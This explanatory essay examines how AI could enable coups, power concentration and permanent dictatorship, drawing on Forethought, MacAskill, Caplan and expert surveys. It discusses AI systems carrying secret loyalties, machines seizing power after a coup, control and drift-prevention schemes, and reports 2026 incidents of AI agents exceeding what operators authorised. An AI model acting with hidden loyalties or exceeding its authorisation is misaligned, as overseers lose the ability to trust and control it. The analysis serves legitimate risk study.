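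Armies could ask for robots that refuse illegal orders, but it is hard to specify when a robot should refuse. Today, military AI follows instructions, and its human operators are responsible for obeying the law. To prevent a coup, a robot would sometimes have to refuse an order that its commander insisted was lawful. Generals have a legitimate reason to resist this, because a robot that wrongly refused to fire during an invasion could get people killed.

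An AI system could also have a secret loyalty, appearing to serve an institution while working for someone else, like a spy. A spy is one person, but thousands of robots might all run copies of one compromised model. An army could therefore insist on robots that obey the law, test them carefully and still end up with a force loyal to someone else. Some researchers thought in 2025 that it would be very difficult to give a prominent AI system a secret loyalty without anyone noticing. They expect this to become easier, but detection methods will also improve, and nobody knows which change will be faster.

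The third danger is that a few people could have much better AI than everyone else. As of April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Rising costs could reduce the number of leading developers further, as could a government merging them into one national project. Companies also use new models internally for months before releasing them, and those months would matter much more if AI were speeding up its own development. A chief executive or president might also demand access that ordinary employees didn't have.

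### Three routes to power

The simplest route is to take over an army that already relies on autonomous machines. This could be done by a president whom the machines obey, someone they were secretly designed to obey, or a group with cyber skills so far ahead of everyone else's that it could hack them. The machines wouldn't need to replace every soldier. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening.

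Someone might instead build a private force. Today, this would take thousands of people and several years, and the government would notice. If AI could design weapons and robots could make them, there would be no engineers or factory workers to raise the alarm. In one of the report's scenarios, a company has replaced its whole workforce and owns a huge number of factories. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive orders the factories to produce tiny armed drones.

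An elected leader could also dismantle the checks on his own power. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many soldiers avoided using force, and 190 lawmakers got inside and voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon backed down about six hours after declaring it. Robots that obeyed only the president could have kept the lawmakers out.

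A patient leader could seize a state without robots by replacing officials who might object with software that does what he wants, above all in bodies meant to restrain him, such as electoral commissions. Governments also have many legal powers that they rarely use because they have too few staff. A tax office that can audit 2 per cent of businesses each year might use cheap AI to audit every business that donates to the opposition, and each audit could be legal. This route is the most plausible because it needs the least new technology, and leaders have already dismantled democracies by similar methods without AI.

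AI could also make an ordinary military coup easier. If most officers relied on the same AI adviser, plotters who controlled it could use it to tell them all at once that the coup had already succeeded. The adviser would play the role that a radio station plays in Singh's account, except that each officer would consult it privately and trust it.

No one has yet carried out such a coup. The scenarios are relevant to the long-run future because a group that seized one country might go on to dominate the rest. Davidson and his co-authors think this could happen if AI gave that country an overwhelming lead over all others. AI might also help the group stay in power indefinitely.

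### When a state no longer needs its citizens

Citizens could also lose power gradually, without anyone planning to take it. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson have argued that industry helped democracy spread, partly because it gave the rich less to fear from sharing power. Landowners feared that poor voters would divide up their estates, but a factory is harder to divide than a field, and its owners benefit from schools that produce skilled workers. Refusing to share power also became more dangerous, because crowds could gather more easily in cities and governments needed ordinary men for mass armies.

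If machines did all the work and all the fighting, most of these reasons would disappear. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine develop this idea in The Intelligence Curse (2025), arguing that states and companies invest in people because people make them money and can threaten their hold on power. A government that earned its income by taxing AI companies would gain nothing financially from a good school. Parents might still want human teachers, but the government would have less reason to pay them.

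Drago and Laine compare this with countries that depend on oil revenue. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly more than $8,000 a year per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to nine in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed extremely poor while the president's circle kept the money.

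Oman's success shows that a ruler who doesn't need his people's taxes may still look after them. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who made the comparison, think rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine accept this but doubt that the threat would protect people from a government with advanced AI, which could detect most plots and use drones against an uprising. A ruler who had bought off his subjects could also withdraw their benefits once he stopped fearing them.

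Researchers have long disagreed about whether oil harms democracy in general. Many studies found that countries with more oil were less democratic. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, object that these countries may differ in other lasting ways that the studies missed. Saudi Arabia, for instance, was a monarchy before anyone found oil there. When Haber and Menaldo looked at changes within each country over time, they found no sign that dependence on oil or minerals undermined democracy. Andersen and Ross (2012), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed their data and agreed that this might be true before the 1970s. But they found that since about 1980, oil had made dictatorships much less likely to become democratic. They think this is because foreign companies kept much of the profit until the 1970s, when governments in developing countries took it over.

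Oil wealth doesn't always go with dictatorship. According to *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, oil-rich countries in Latin America have been more democratic on average than their neighbours, and the region's dictatorships with oil were more likely to become democracies. The article also lists Norway, Canada and Denmark as major oil producers that are stable democracies. Norway was already a working democracy with little corruption when it discovered oil, and its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 per citizen.

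So income that doesn't depend on citizens seems to help dictators keep power more than it threatens established democracies. This is somewhat reassuring for democracies that are about to get rich from AI. But an oil state still needs people for its army and civil service, and its oil may run out. A government with advanced AI might need hardly anyone, so the experience of oil states could lead us to underestimate the danger.

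Voting also gives people power that doesn't depend on their work. Retired people produce little that a government can tax, yet parties compete for their votes. As long as elections decide who governs, people without jobs could vote themselves a share of the income from AI. But that requires officials to count the votes honestly and soldiers to accept the result. If a leader had already replaced those officials and soldiers with obedient machines, citizens who had lost their economic value would also have lost the people who enforced their votes.

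### What might stop a plot?

If several companies and government agencies had equally good AI, they could use it to expose or block a coup plot, by finding weaknesses in military networks before the plotters did and warning officials about suspicious activity. Forethought agrees that the danger is much greater when one project is far ahead, but thinks it would still be serious with several. Once robots have surrounded parliament, a company with an excellent model but no weapons can't do much to stop them. Competition therefore protects people best before a coup begins, or when the army's machines come from rival suppliers.

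Armies also buy equipment slowly. The Pentagon chose a company to build the F-35 fighter in 2001, and the first squadron was not ready for combat until 2015. Wartime buying is faster, as Ukraine has shown with its drones, but drones that explode on impact can't guard a ministry for long. The report replies that fear of a rival could rush robots into service, and that a partly automated army might be enough. Slow procurement would still give a country years to notice the danger, unless a war or an arms race sped up buying, but it wouldn't stop an elected leader who worked through the civil service.

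Machines also need space, metal and electricity, however well they are designed. The US Army's 2006 manual on fighting insurgents suggested at least 20 troops for every 1,000 inhabitants. By that rule, holding down a country of 50 million would take a million robots. At $20,000 each, they would cost $20 billion, which a large state could afford. A private company might raise the money too, but it would struggle to hide the factories and their supplies. Seizing a capital takes far fewer machines than occupying a country. But until machines could do nearly all the country's work, the new rulers would still depend on people who could refuse to run the ports and hospitals.

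Public resistance has often defeated coups and dictators, but its success has usually depended partly on what soldiers did. Democracy Paradox quotes Singh's example of Egypt in 2011, when the president fell because crowds filled the streets and the army forced him out instead of shooting the protesters. Machines could fire on a crowd without hesitation, which would remove much of what makes a protest effective. Strikes would also lose force as machines took over more of the work. If people do 95 per cent of a country's work and nine-tenths of them strike, about 86 per cent of the work stops. If people do half the work, the same strike stops 45 per cent, which would still paralyse most governments, but if they do only 5 per cent, it stops less than 5 per cent.

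Finally, the machines might not obey the plotters. Someone planning a coup can't fully rehearse it, and one software fault could disable all ten automated units at once. That might deter a cautious plotter, but a reckless one could decide that the machines were still a safer choice than soldiers, who might also refuse. If he was wrong, the machines might seize power themselves after helping him take it.

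AI that reliably followed the law, by contrast, might even be a better safeguard against a coup than soldiers, because it wouldn't switch sides when a plot seemed to be winning, and nobody could threaten it with execution. But it would need a way to tell what the law required. In a constitutional crisis, the president and parliament may each declare the other's orders illegal, and the AI would have to decide which to obey.

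## Could a dictatorship that relies on AI last indefinitely?

Idi Amin seized Uganda in a coup in 1971, and eight years later the Tanzanian army drove him out. To change humanity's long-run future, a group that used AI to take over a state would have to hold on to it for vastly longer than any dictatorship has lasted so far.

### How dictatorships end

Foreign armies ended some dictatorships, including Amin's and Hitler's, and popular revolts ended others, often with help from insiders. In Tunisia in 2011, weeks of protest drove out President Ben Ali, after which officers and officials who had supported him helped the country move towards democracy. Splits within the elite can lead to coups, and sometimes a new leader loosens the regime's control himself, as Mikhail Gorbachev did in the Soviet Union. Economic failure usually ends a dictatorship in one of these ways, for example when the government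 can no longer pay its soldiers.

*Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) identifies 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010. It defines a regime by the rules that decide which group its leaders come from and whose interests count, so Iran's monarchy and the clerical government that replaced it in 1979 are separate regimes. The median regime lasted 14 years. Monarchies were the most durable, with about a 2 per cent chance of falling each year, compared with about 13 per cent for military juntas.

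Force, in the form of coups, uprisings, insurgencies or invasions, ended more than 80 per cent of the one-man dictatorships that fell and more than 60 per cent of the regimes run by a dominant party. Military juntas were more likely to leave power by losing an election or changing the rules themselves. A loyal automated army would protect a ruler from most coups and uprisings, but it would not stop his successors from changing the rules.

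More than half of the regimes that fell gave way to another autocracy. A country can therefore stay unfree for much longer than any one regime lasts, and in principle a long series of short dictatorships could do as much harm as a single permanent one. But every change of regime is a chance for something better, and since the Cold War a larger share of these changes has led to democracy.

### From decades to a million years

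If a regime has the same chance *r* of falling every year, its chance of surviving for *t* years is:

(1 − *r*)^*t*

If 5 per cent of surviving regimes end each year, half will be gone in about 14 years, which matches the median that Geddes and colleagues found. Only about 0.6 per cent would last a century. Even at the 2 per cent annual rate for monarchies, only about 13 per cent would last that long.

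A regime has at least an even chance of lasting a million years only if its yearly risk of ending is below about seven in ten million, some 70,000 times lower than 5 per cent. Cutting a 5 per cent risk by 99 per cent would give it only an even chance of lasting 1,400 years. So a dictatorship could become much safer and still be far from permanent. Suppose AI protected a regime perfectly against invasion, revolt and coups, but a new ruler took over every 25 years and each had a 1 per cent chance of giving people their freedom. The regime would have an even chance of ending within about 1,700 years.

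However, the formula assumes that the risk never changes. A regime that lowered its risk over time could last much longer than its early record suggested.

### Succession and the outside world

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession is the main weakness of totalitarian regimes (*The Totalitarian Threat*, 2008 book chapter; summarised in a 2005 Econlib blog post). After Stalin died, the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people. After Mao died, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives and moved towards a market economy. Neither change followed defeat in a war, and the Communist Party stayed in power in both countries.

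Rulers could try to choose successors who share their beliefs, but Caplan argues that freer countries make this difficult. A totalitarian state that wants to keep up with its rivals has to let some of its future leaders study foreign ideas and deal with foreigners, who are visibly richer and happier. Some of those leaders then lose faith in the system. If the state shuts itself off, it falls dangerously far behind. A totalitarian world government would escape this dilemma because it would have no rivals, and nobody inside it could point to a better-run country. Caplan therefore worries most about technology that solves the succession problem and about any movement towards world government.

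When a dictator dies in office, the regime usually survives. Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor studied all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. The regime was still in place a year later in 87 per cent of cases, compared with 43 per cent when leaders left in other ways, according to ScienceBlog's *When dictators die, stability reigns*. The comparison probably exaggerates how much it matters how a leader leaves, because a dictator who keeps power until he dies usually has a secure regime, and the other exits include coups and invasions meant to bring the regime down.

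These figures also measure whether a regime survives its leader's death, while Caplan was concerned with whether it stays totalitarian. China's regime survived Mao's death but became much less totalitarian within a few years. So a dictator's death rarely topples the system, but it can still change how the system treats people. North Korea is harder for Caplan to explain, because the Kim family has passed power from father to son twice and has kept the country harshly totalitarian since the 1940s, despite bordering a far richer South Korea. This has left the country poor and dependent on China, as we would expect from his dilemma, and such a weak state could not dominate the world.

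Most dictators today lose power before they would die of old age. Anders Sandberg, a researcher who studies long-term risks, estimated that abolishing ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years. But in a regime that had already dealt with coups, revolts and foreign enemies, the dictator's death would be one of the main remaining causes of change.

### How AGI might keep a ruler's goals

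AGI might remove all of these causes at once. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* gives the most detailed argument that it could. The argument depends on someone being able to do four things: preserve a set of goals exactly, build AI systems that carry them out, stop those systems from drifting away from the goals, and prevent anyone or anything else from interrupting the systems.

Suppose a dictator wants his descendants to rule forever under a creed he has written. After his death, questions might come up that the creed doesn't cover, such as whether a clone counts as a descendant. Nobody could ask him, just as nobody today can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a new technology. But an AI system could spend years questioning him about difficult cases while he was alive, then answer new ones as he would have. If scientists learned to copy human brains into computers, he could even leave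 a copy of himself.

Computers can store such a system almost perfectly. The simplest method is to keep several copies and restore any that differ from the majority. If each of three copies of a piece of data has a one in 1,000 chance of going wrong between checks, the chance that at least two go wrong is about three in a million. More copies or better codes reduce the risk much further, and keeping the copies in different places prevents a single earthquake or fire from destroying them all. Finnveden and colleagues consider this step solid.

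The regime could then have machines act on the stored goals. Human officials also want money, status and safety for their families, and any of these can lead them to betray a ruler. AGI could do all the work the regime needed, and engineers might be able to build systems that pursued only the creed's goals. Nobody yet knows how to do this reliably, but a dictator who already controlled the world would face an easier version of the alignment problem than today's AI companies do. His systems would need only human-level ability, and they could be slow and expensive because he could ban better ones. He could spend decades testing them before handing over anything important. He might also accept small differences between their goals and his own, since human heirs would differ from him even more. Finnveden and colleagues therefore think this version of the problem is probably solvable, given enough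 time and money.

### Preventing drift

A perfect copy of the original goals does not guarantee that a working system will keep following them. An AI system that runs a country has to keep learning, and if its goals are mixed up with its other knowledge, as they seem to be in people, learning might change them. The regime could respond by regularly resetting its systems to an earlier state. When a hard question came up, it could start a fresh copy of the original system, tell it only what it needed to know and ask for a ruling. Other copies could watch the more experienced systems and stop them if they did anything dangerous. (If these systems had feelings, treating them this way might be a moral catastrophe in itself, but that would hardly deter a ruthless dictator.)

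The regime could also take votes. Suppose five copies judge whether a proposed law fits the creed, and each has a 10 per cent chance of getting it wrong. If their errors are independent, at least three are wrong with probability:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

A majority of the five judges is therefore wrong in under 1 per cent of cases, which is still far too often for a regime that hopes to last a million years. If the judges voted once a year and a wrong decision would destroy the regime, it would have an even chance of ending within about 80 years. With 25 judges, the chance of a wrong majority falls to less than two in ten million, which is low enough to meet the million-year standard.

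This gain disappears if the judges make the same mistakes, which is likely if they are copies of one system. If one question in 1,000 misleads all of them in the same way, adding more judges can't reduce the risk below one in 1,000. The regime would then have an even chance of ending within about 700 years.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest giving each copy the facts in a different order, or letting copies that know less question those that know more. If the copies kept disagreeing on a question, the regime could avoid it and choose a safe option, even if it wasn't the best. At the extreme, it could forbid philosophy and stop technological progress so that few new questions arose. Comparing the copies would reveal many errors, but it could miss a mistake that all of them shared from the start, because they would agree. Finnveden and colleagues admit that they cannot identify and rule out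 every source of drift, and they are less sure of this part of the argument than of the part about storage.

### Could anyone interrupt it?

Natural disasters would be a fairly small danger. Ord put the risk that nature destroys humanity's potential at about one in 10,000 per century, or one in a million per year. A regime facing only that risk would last about a million years on average. An AI-run state could survive disasters better than people, since its machines would not catch diseases, and nuclear power or stored fuel would keep them running if volcanic dust blocked the sun. The sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, but the regime would have about a billion years to move elsewhere.

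People are a bigger threat, but a regime that already dominated the world militarily and economically could assign an AI system to watch each person all the time. Eight of the A100 chips that AI companies were using in 2022 could probably do at least as much computing as a human brain, and renting them cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times the world's output. But the price of computing has historically fallen between sixfold and 300-fold per decade. If that continued, the cost would fall a hundredfold within about eight to 26 years, to about 7 per cent of the world's 2022 output.

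A dominant regime might not need to watch people nearly as closely. It would mainly have to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or settling in space beyond its reach. It could even let them criticise it freely, because its survival would not depend on any human's loyalty. Finnveden and colleagues see hacking as the biggest uncertainty, since a single flaw might disable a highly centralised state everywhere at once. They add that aliens could also interfere, but the models they use suggest that humanity will probably not meet any for billions of years.

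They claim that all this is feasible, not that it is likely. They are most confident that a regime could last millions of years on Earth, since it could avoid new problems by refusing to change at all. They think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years if no aliens interfered. But they accept that hardly anyone may want to build an institution they couldn't later change, and that people who thought for long enough might come to agree about what is good.

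One general argument for expecting some kind of stability eventually is that even a small yearly chance of entering a permanent state adds up. If the chance is 0.1 per cent a year, there is a 50 per cent chance of entering such a state within about 700 years. This argument doesn't show that the permanent state would be a dictatorship, or that it would begin this century.

### Rulers who never die

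Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, by MacAskill, describes several more ways today's rulers could shape the distant future. The simplest is that they might live that long. Rulers have long wanted this. Kim Il-Sung, the founder of North Korea, paid for research into extending life and received blood transfusions from young people, according to 80,000 Hours. Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan spent millions from the state budget on similar research, which reportedly produced only a yoghurt drink.

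AGI might speed up medicine enough to succeed where they failed. It could also produce a digital imitation of a ruler. MacAskill imagines Stalin training an AI system to copy his personality, then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it. Such a regime would never have to choose a successor. But the copies might not stay united, since each might want power for itself, as Stalin did. Finnveden and colleagues point out this problem with copied human minds and expect specially designed systems to be more reliable.

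Even rulers who accepted death could choose what the next generation wants. Most future beings might be AI systems whose makers chose their preferences, and parents or governments might be able to do the same for human children. Children have often rejected their parents' beliefs, and much moral progress may have depended on this. That source of change could disappear even without a dictator, if all parents made sure their children agreed with them.

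People might also make their own beliefs permanent. A fanatic could have a doctor or programmer alter his mind so that no evidence could weaken his faith, and a political party could expect its members to do the same to prove their loyalty. If people who had done this held power and lived for thousands of years, they might never reconsider.

A regime could last indefinitely even if none of this technology was perfect when it took power. MacAskill describes rulers who secure themselves for ten years, use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose they have a 90 per cent chance of surviving the first period, and each later period is twice as long as the one before. If the risk stays at 10 per cent per period, they have about a 17 per cent chance of lasting a million years, which takes 17 periods. If they also halve the risk each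 period, the chance is about 81 per cent. Both figures assume that rulers can keep lowering the yearly risk, which no past regime has done for long.

### Do the effects of our actions wash out?

Some people who care about the distant future argue that only extinction has lasting effects. Empires fall and religions change, so on this view a tyranny in the 21st century would make no predictable difference a million years later.

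MacAskill answers that constant change in the past does not prove that change will continue. A roulette ball bounces unpredictably while the wheel spins, but it always ends up in one slot. Societies have kept changing because rulers die, children disagree with their parents, new inventions upset the balance of power and foreigners invade. If technology removed those causes, the changes would stop too. Inventions would eventually run out anyway, once civilisation had discovered nearly everything it could.

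He also accuses the objectors of inconsistency. Many of them work to prevent AI systems from taking over the world. But a takeover would probably produce a civilisation of AI systems, so calling it a disaster for the distant future requires judging which kind of civilisation would be better. MacAskill sees no strong reason why someone could make that judgement but not compare two human-run futures.

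His reply makes a convincing case that effects can persist. Anyone who thinks they will fade needs to name a cause of change that would still operate in a world where rulers don't die and machines obey them. His case is weaker on predictability, because an effect can last without being predictable. Nobody in ancient Rome could have said which emperor would do the most for people in 2026. A permanent dictatorship is one of the easier cases to judge, because the people who win a struggle for total power are more likely than most to be cruel, and a dictator need never listen to anyone who thinks he is wrong. It is much harder to say which of two democracies would have the better influence over a million years.

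### Competition and decay

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that anyone could freeze values so easily. In *On Value Drift* (2018) and other essays, he points out that values have drifted throughout history, and he expects competition to keep changing them. He has also written about how complicated systems rot. As programmers repeatedly adapt a large program, it becomes harder to change, until starting afresh is easier. An AI government might decay in the same way as it adapted to new conditions.

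The regime could partly guard against decay by resetting its AI to an earlier copy. But a copy made in 2050 might know too little about the world of the year 5000 to be useful. The regime would have to either teach it nearly 3,000 years of history, which would bring back the danger of drift, or prevent the world from changing so much. Stopping change seems possible for a regime without rivals, but it would leave the regime poorer and less capable than it could have been.

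In a 2021 essay, Holden Karnofsky called lock-in a weak point of his argument that this may be the most important century in history. He could see how technology might remove most causes of change, such as death and natural disasters, but he was less sure it could remove competition between powers.

If several powers survive, Hanson and Karnofsky have the stronger argument. A dictatorship that banned new ideas to protect its AI systems from drift would fall behind a rival that allowed them. This is Caplan's dilemma applied to AI systems instead of party officials. War would also remain possible. If rivalry gave the regime just a one in 1,000 chance of being destroyed each year, it would have about a 50% chance of falling within 700 years.

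MacAskill suggests two ways round this. Rival governments could build AI systems that enforced a permanent treaty between them, provided each could inspect the other's machines. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that every power kept what it had. He concedes that defenders have never kept this advantage for long (cannon eventually overcame castles, for example), but he thinks it might last once technology stopped advancing. The distances between stars might also protect whoever settled each star first. A permanent dictatorship could then exist without ruling everyone, though it would control only part of the future.

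Whether a dictatorship that relies on AI could last indefinitely seems to depend mainly on whether it has rivals. How one power might come to dominate the others is a separate question. If none ever does, the argument for a permanent regime requires either a perfect treaty or a lasting advantage for defenders.

### Would a tyrant's machines see the light?

A more hopeful objection is that careful moral thought might lead everyone to similar conclusions. If some moral claims are true, an intelligent system that set out to enforce a cruel creed might eventually discover that the creed was wrong. Finnveden and colleagues accept that their argument would then fail for any institution that took philosophy seriously, because many starting points would lead to the same conclusions.

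A dictator could prevent moral convergence by forbidding his AI systems to think about moral questions. He could also build systems that understood the moral arguments perfectly but did not care about them, as seems to be true of some intelligent criminals. Moral convergence would therefore help most in societies that let people and machines reflect freely, which need it least. It would offer some hope under a dictator who kept an open mind, but fear of losing power gives dictators a strong reason not to keep one.

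### What if the ruler cannot control his AI?

The most practical objection is that the ruler's machines might not obey him. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents at leading companies went beyond what their operators had authorised. Those companies had the most experience of controlling such agents, so a dictator in a hurry would probably do no better.

The incidents are strong evidence against trusting today's systems to run a state, but weaker evidence about what engineers could achieve in a hundred years. A ruler could keep human soldiers and officials while his researchers tried to build systems he could trust, and accept the ordinary risk of a coup in the meantime. If that risk were 5 per cent a year, though, he would have only about a 13 per cent chance of lasting 40 years, so he would probably be overthrown if the research took decades.

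If a dictator handed power to AI systems too early, they might rule in his place. This risk gives a reason to doubt that a human dictator could last forever, but much less reason to expect people to regain control of their future.

### Using the same methods to protect democracy

A democracy could also use these methods. It could train AI systems to enforce its constitution, store copies of them in many places and start up the original version to check the others. A thousand years from now, these systems could still refuse to help a president cancel an election. They could prevent an armed revolt while letting voters replace the government or change the law. Finnveden and colleagues think some such stability may be necessary, since a free society that could fall to a dictator in any year would probably fall eventually.

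Some constitutions already prevent any majority from changing a few principles. Germany's, adopted in 1949, forbids amendments that would abolish democracy or remove the protection of human dignity. That rule depends on judges, officials and soldiers to uphold it, whereas an AI system could keep enforcing it even after all of them had stopped.

A constitution enforced by AI could preserve a terrible mistake. The American constitution of 1787 stopped Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808 and barred any amendment to that rule before then. Americans could abolish slavery in 1865 because the constitution could be amended. If machines had enforced everything its framers believed, slavery might never have ended. A safer design would protect the means of correcting mistakes, such as free elections and a free press, and leave nearly everything else to later generations.

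Even that design would leave hard decisions to the AI. Suppose 80 per cent of voters chose to end elections after a popular president had spent years controlling what they read. The AI would have to decide whether this was a free choice to respect or the kind of takeover it was built to stop, and the people who trained it would have determined its answer long before the vote.

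## How likely is a lasting diversion?

Even if an AI-run dictatorship could last for millions of years, we would need to know how likely one is to arise. Nobody can work this out from past cases, because there are none. A few people have published estimates, ranging from a fraction of 1 per cent to 10 per cent or more, but these are mostly estimates of different things.

### What the published estimates measure

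| Source | What would have to happen | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan (2008) | A totalitarian world government emerges and then lasts at least 1,000 years | Next 1,000 years | 5% |
| 80,000 Hours | A leader or group gains a decisive advantage over rivals and entrenches its rule | About a century | 0.3% |
| Ord (2020) | Nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe | Next 100 years | About 0.1% |
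| Ord (2020) | "Other" human-made dangers cause one | Next 100 years | About 2% |
| Ord (2020) | AI with the wrong goals causes one | Next 100 years | About 10% |

Caplan's figure is closer to that of 80,000 Hours than it looks, because it covers a period ten times as long. A 5 per cent risk spread evenly over a thousand years is about 0.5 per cent per century. Caplan's estimate also depends heavily on how many countries there will be. In a passage that 80,000 Hours quotes, he puts the chance at 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and at 25 per cent if only one is left. If those were the only two possibilities, his 5 per cent would imply about a 20 per cent chance of a single world state. Someone who thinks a world state is much less likely than that should probably reject his 5 per cent, even if they agree with him about how dictatorships survive.

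80,000 Hours put the chance of permanent rule at about 0.3 per cent by multiplying three guesses: a 25 per cent chance that technology will make it possible, a 25 per cent chance that someone will then try it, and a 5 per cent chance that they will succeed. The last guess is low partly because the organisation expects the rest of the world to resist, so the estimate is a poor argument for leaving the problem alone.

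Ord gave no separate figure for dictatorship. A permanent dystopia would presumably come under his "other" dangers, along with hazards such as advanced nanotechnology, so his estimate for dystopia alone should be below 2 per cent. He thought nuclear war itself unlikely to destroy humanity's potential, but guessed that great-power war, as a risk factor, adds more than a percentage point to the total risk. That figure overlaps with his others.

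MacAskill's figure, in his essay for Forethought, is not a probability of disaster. He expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible values are spread. Suppose the future will be either excellent (worth 1) or worthless (worth 0), with equal chances. The variance is then 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If events this century shifted the odds to 79 to 21, the variance would fall by about a third:

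0.79 × 0.21 ≈ 0.17

The odds could shift towards either outcome, so a good constitution that lasted would count as much as a bad dictatorship. MacAskill thinks most of the fall will come from causes other than extinction or AI disempowering humanity, but he doesn't say how much will come from war or oppression. The figure is his personal judgement and depends on AGI arriving this century, which he considers very likely.

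### Forecasters and AI researchers

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting world events, and experts on catastrophic risks. They debated for months and estimated the risks up to 2100. The experts' median estimate for human extinction caused by AI was about 3 per cent, roughly ten times the superforecasters' median. The two groups were closer on nuclear war. The experts gave an 8 per cent chance that a nuclear war would kill at least a tenth of humanity, and the superforecasters gave 4 per cent. These questions were about deaths, so a world dictatorship that kept its subjects alive would not have counted.

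In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about the risks by 2030, a much nearer date. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous estimates, read one another's reasons and then revise their estimates. On average, the experts saw an 18 per cent chance that AI-driven concentration of power would cause catastrophic harm by then, and a 21 per cent chance that weapons and cyberattacks would. They expected these chances to fall to 11 and 12 per cent, respectively, if governments and companies took affordable precautions.

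These numbers are so high mainly because the study defined catastrophe broadly. It included "authoritarian lock-in", but also any financial loss of more than $100 billion, about a thousandth of the world's yearly output. We can't tell from the averages which of these outcomes the experts were thinking of, so the 18 per cent is not an estimate of the chance of a lasting dictatorship.

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, covers its latest survey of people who publish at leading AI conferences and in a leading journal, conducted in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), about 70 per cent thought that authoritarian regimes' use of AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46 per cent for powerful AI with badly set goals and 43 per cent for AI that causes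 a catastrophe. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that in the previous round, in 2023, more than half of respondents had the same level of concern about AI strengthening authoritarian control.

The 2023 survey question asked about "authoritarian rulers" using AI "to control their population" at some point in the next 30 years, according to TIME's *Katja Grace*. Some governments already do this, and a ruler who did it for only five years would fit the description, so respondents' concern is not a forecast of permanent tyranny. A commentary on the 2023 survey, *ai impacts survey december 2023 edition*, also suggests that people may report concern for social reasons, regardless of what they think is likely.

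The survey's respondents did estimate the probability of AI causing human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. The median answer was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023, and about a quarter of respondents gave at least 25 per cent. It isn't clear whether they would have counted rule by an AI-backed dictator, which would leave nearly everyone powerless but keep a human in charge.

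The researchers also disagreed widely. In the 2023 round, the middle 90 per cent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 per cent, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026). Only about 10 per cent of the researchers invited to the latest round replied, and AI Impacts thinks that round reached too few people at the leading companies.

Kauk asked 241 language models the same question, and their median answer was 10 per cent. When he asked for the most likely cause, 88 per cent of the answers were loss of control over AI, and almost none were malicious use, a category that included surveillance and censorship. As Kauk warns, the models were probably repeating what people have written, so their agreement adds almost nothing to the evidence from people.

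### Multiplying guesses

An invented example shows how an estimate like that of 80,000 Hours works, and how badly it can go wrong. Suppose someone makes three guesses about this century:

- there is a 10 per cent chance that a small group will use AI to seize power in a leading state;
- if that happens, there is a 20 per cent chance that the group's power will become global;
- if both happen, there is a 30 per cent chance that its rule will last indefinitely.

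The chance of all three is:

0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.006

Multiplying guesses of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 gives 0.006, or 0.6 per cent. If each guess is three times too high, the right answer is about 0.02 per cent. If each is three times too low, it is 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.9, or about 16 per cent. The highest answer is more than 700 times the lowest, although no guess was wrong by more than a factor of three.

If the three errors were independent, they would often partly cancel, and the result would typically be off by a factor of about seven instead of 27. But all three guesses depend on how capable AI becomes, so someone who is wrong about that will probably be wrong about all three in the same direction.

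The same dependence can distort the answer even if every guess is right on average. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to stall or to take off. If it stalls, the three chances are 2, 4 and 6 per cent. If it takes off, they are 18, 36 and 54 per cent. The averages are still 10, 20 and 30 per cent. But the chance of all three events is about 0.005 per cent if progress stalls and 3.5 per cent if it takes off. The average of those two is about 1.8 per cent, almost three times the original answer.

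The correct figure for the second step is about 33 per cent, rather than the average of 20 per cent used in the original calculation, because a successful seizure of power would be a sign that AI had taken off. The correct figure for the third step is about 53 per cent. Dependence between the steps can also lower the answer. For example, a coup in a leading state would alarm every other nuclear power, and they might arm against the new rulers much faster than against an elected government.

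The answer also depends on how one divides the problem. A sceptic could split the third guess into surviving foreign enemies, surviving rebellion and keeping the AI's goals fixed. Even odds on each would lower that guess from 30 per cent to 12.5 per cent. Someone more worried could point out that a group might also come to rule the world by winning a great war, without a coup.

So a figure such as 0.6 per cent is a very poor guide to the true probability. It is more useful to start with an answer and work out what guesses it would require. Three equal guesses give an answer above 10 per cent only if each is above about 46 per cent, and below one in a million only if each is below 1 per cent. Most people will probably find both sets of guesses hard to defend, but that still leaves a very wide range of answers in between.

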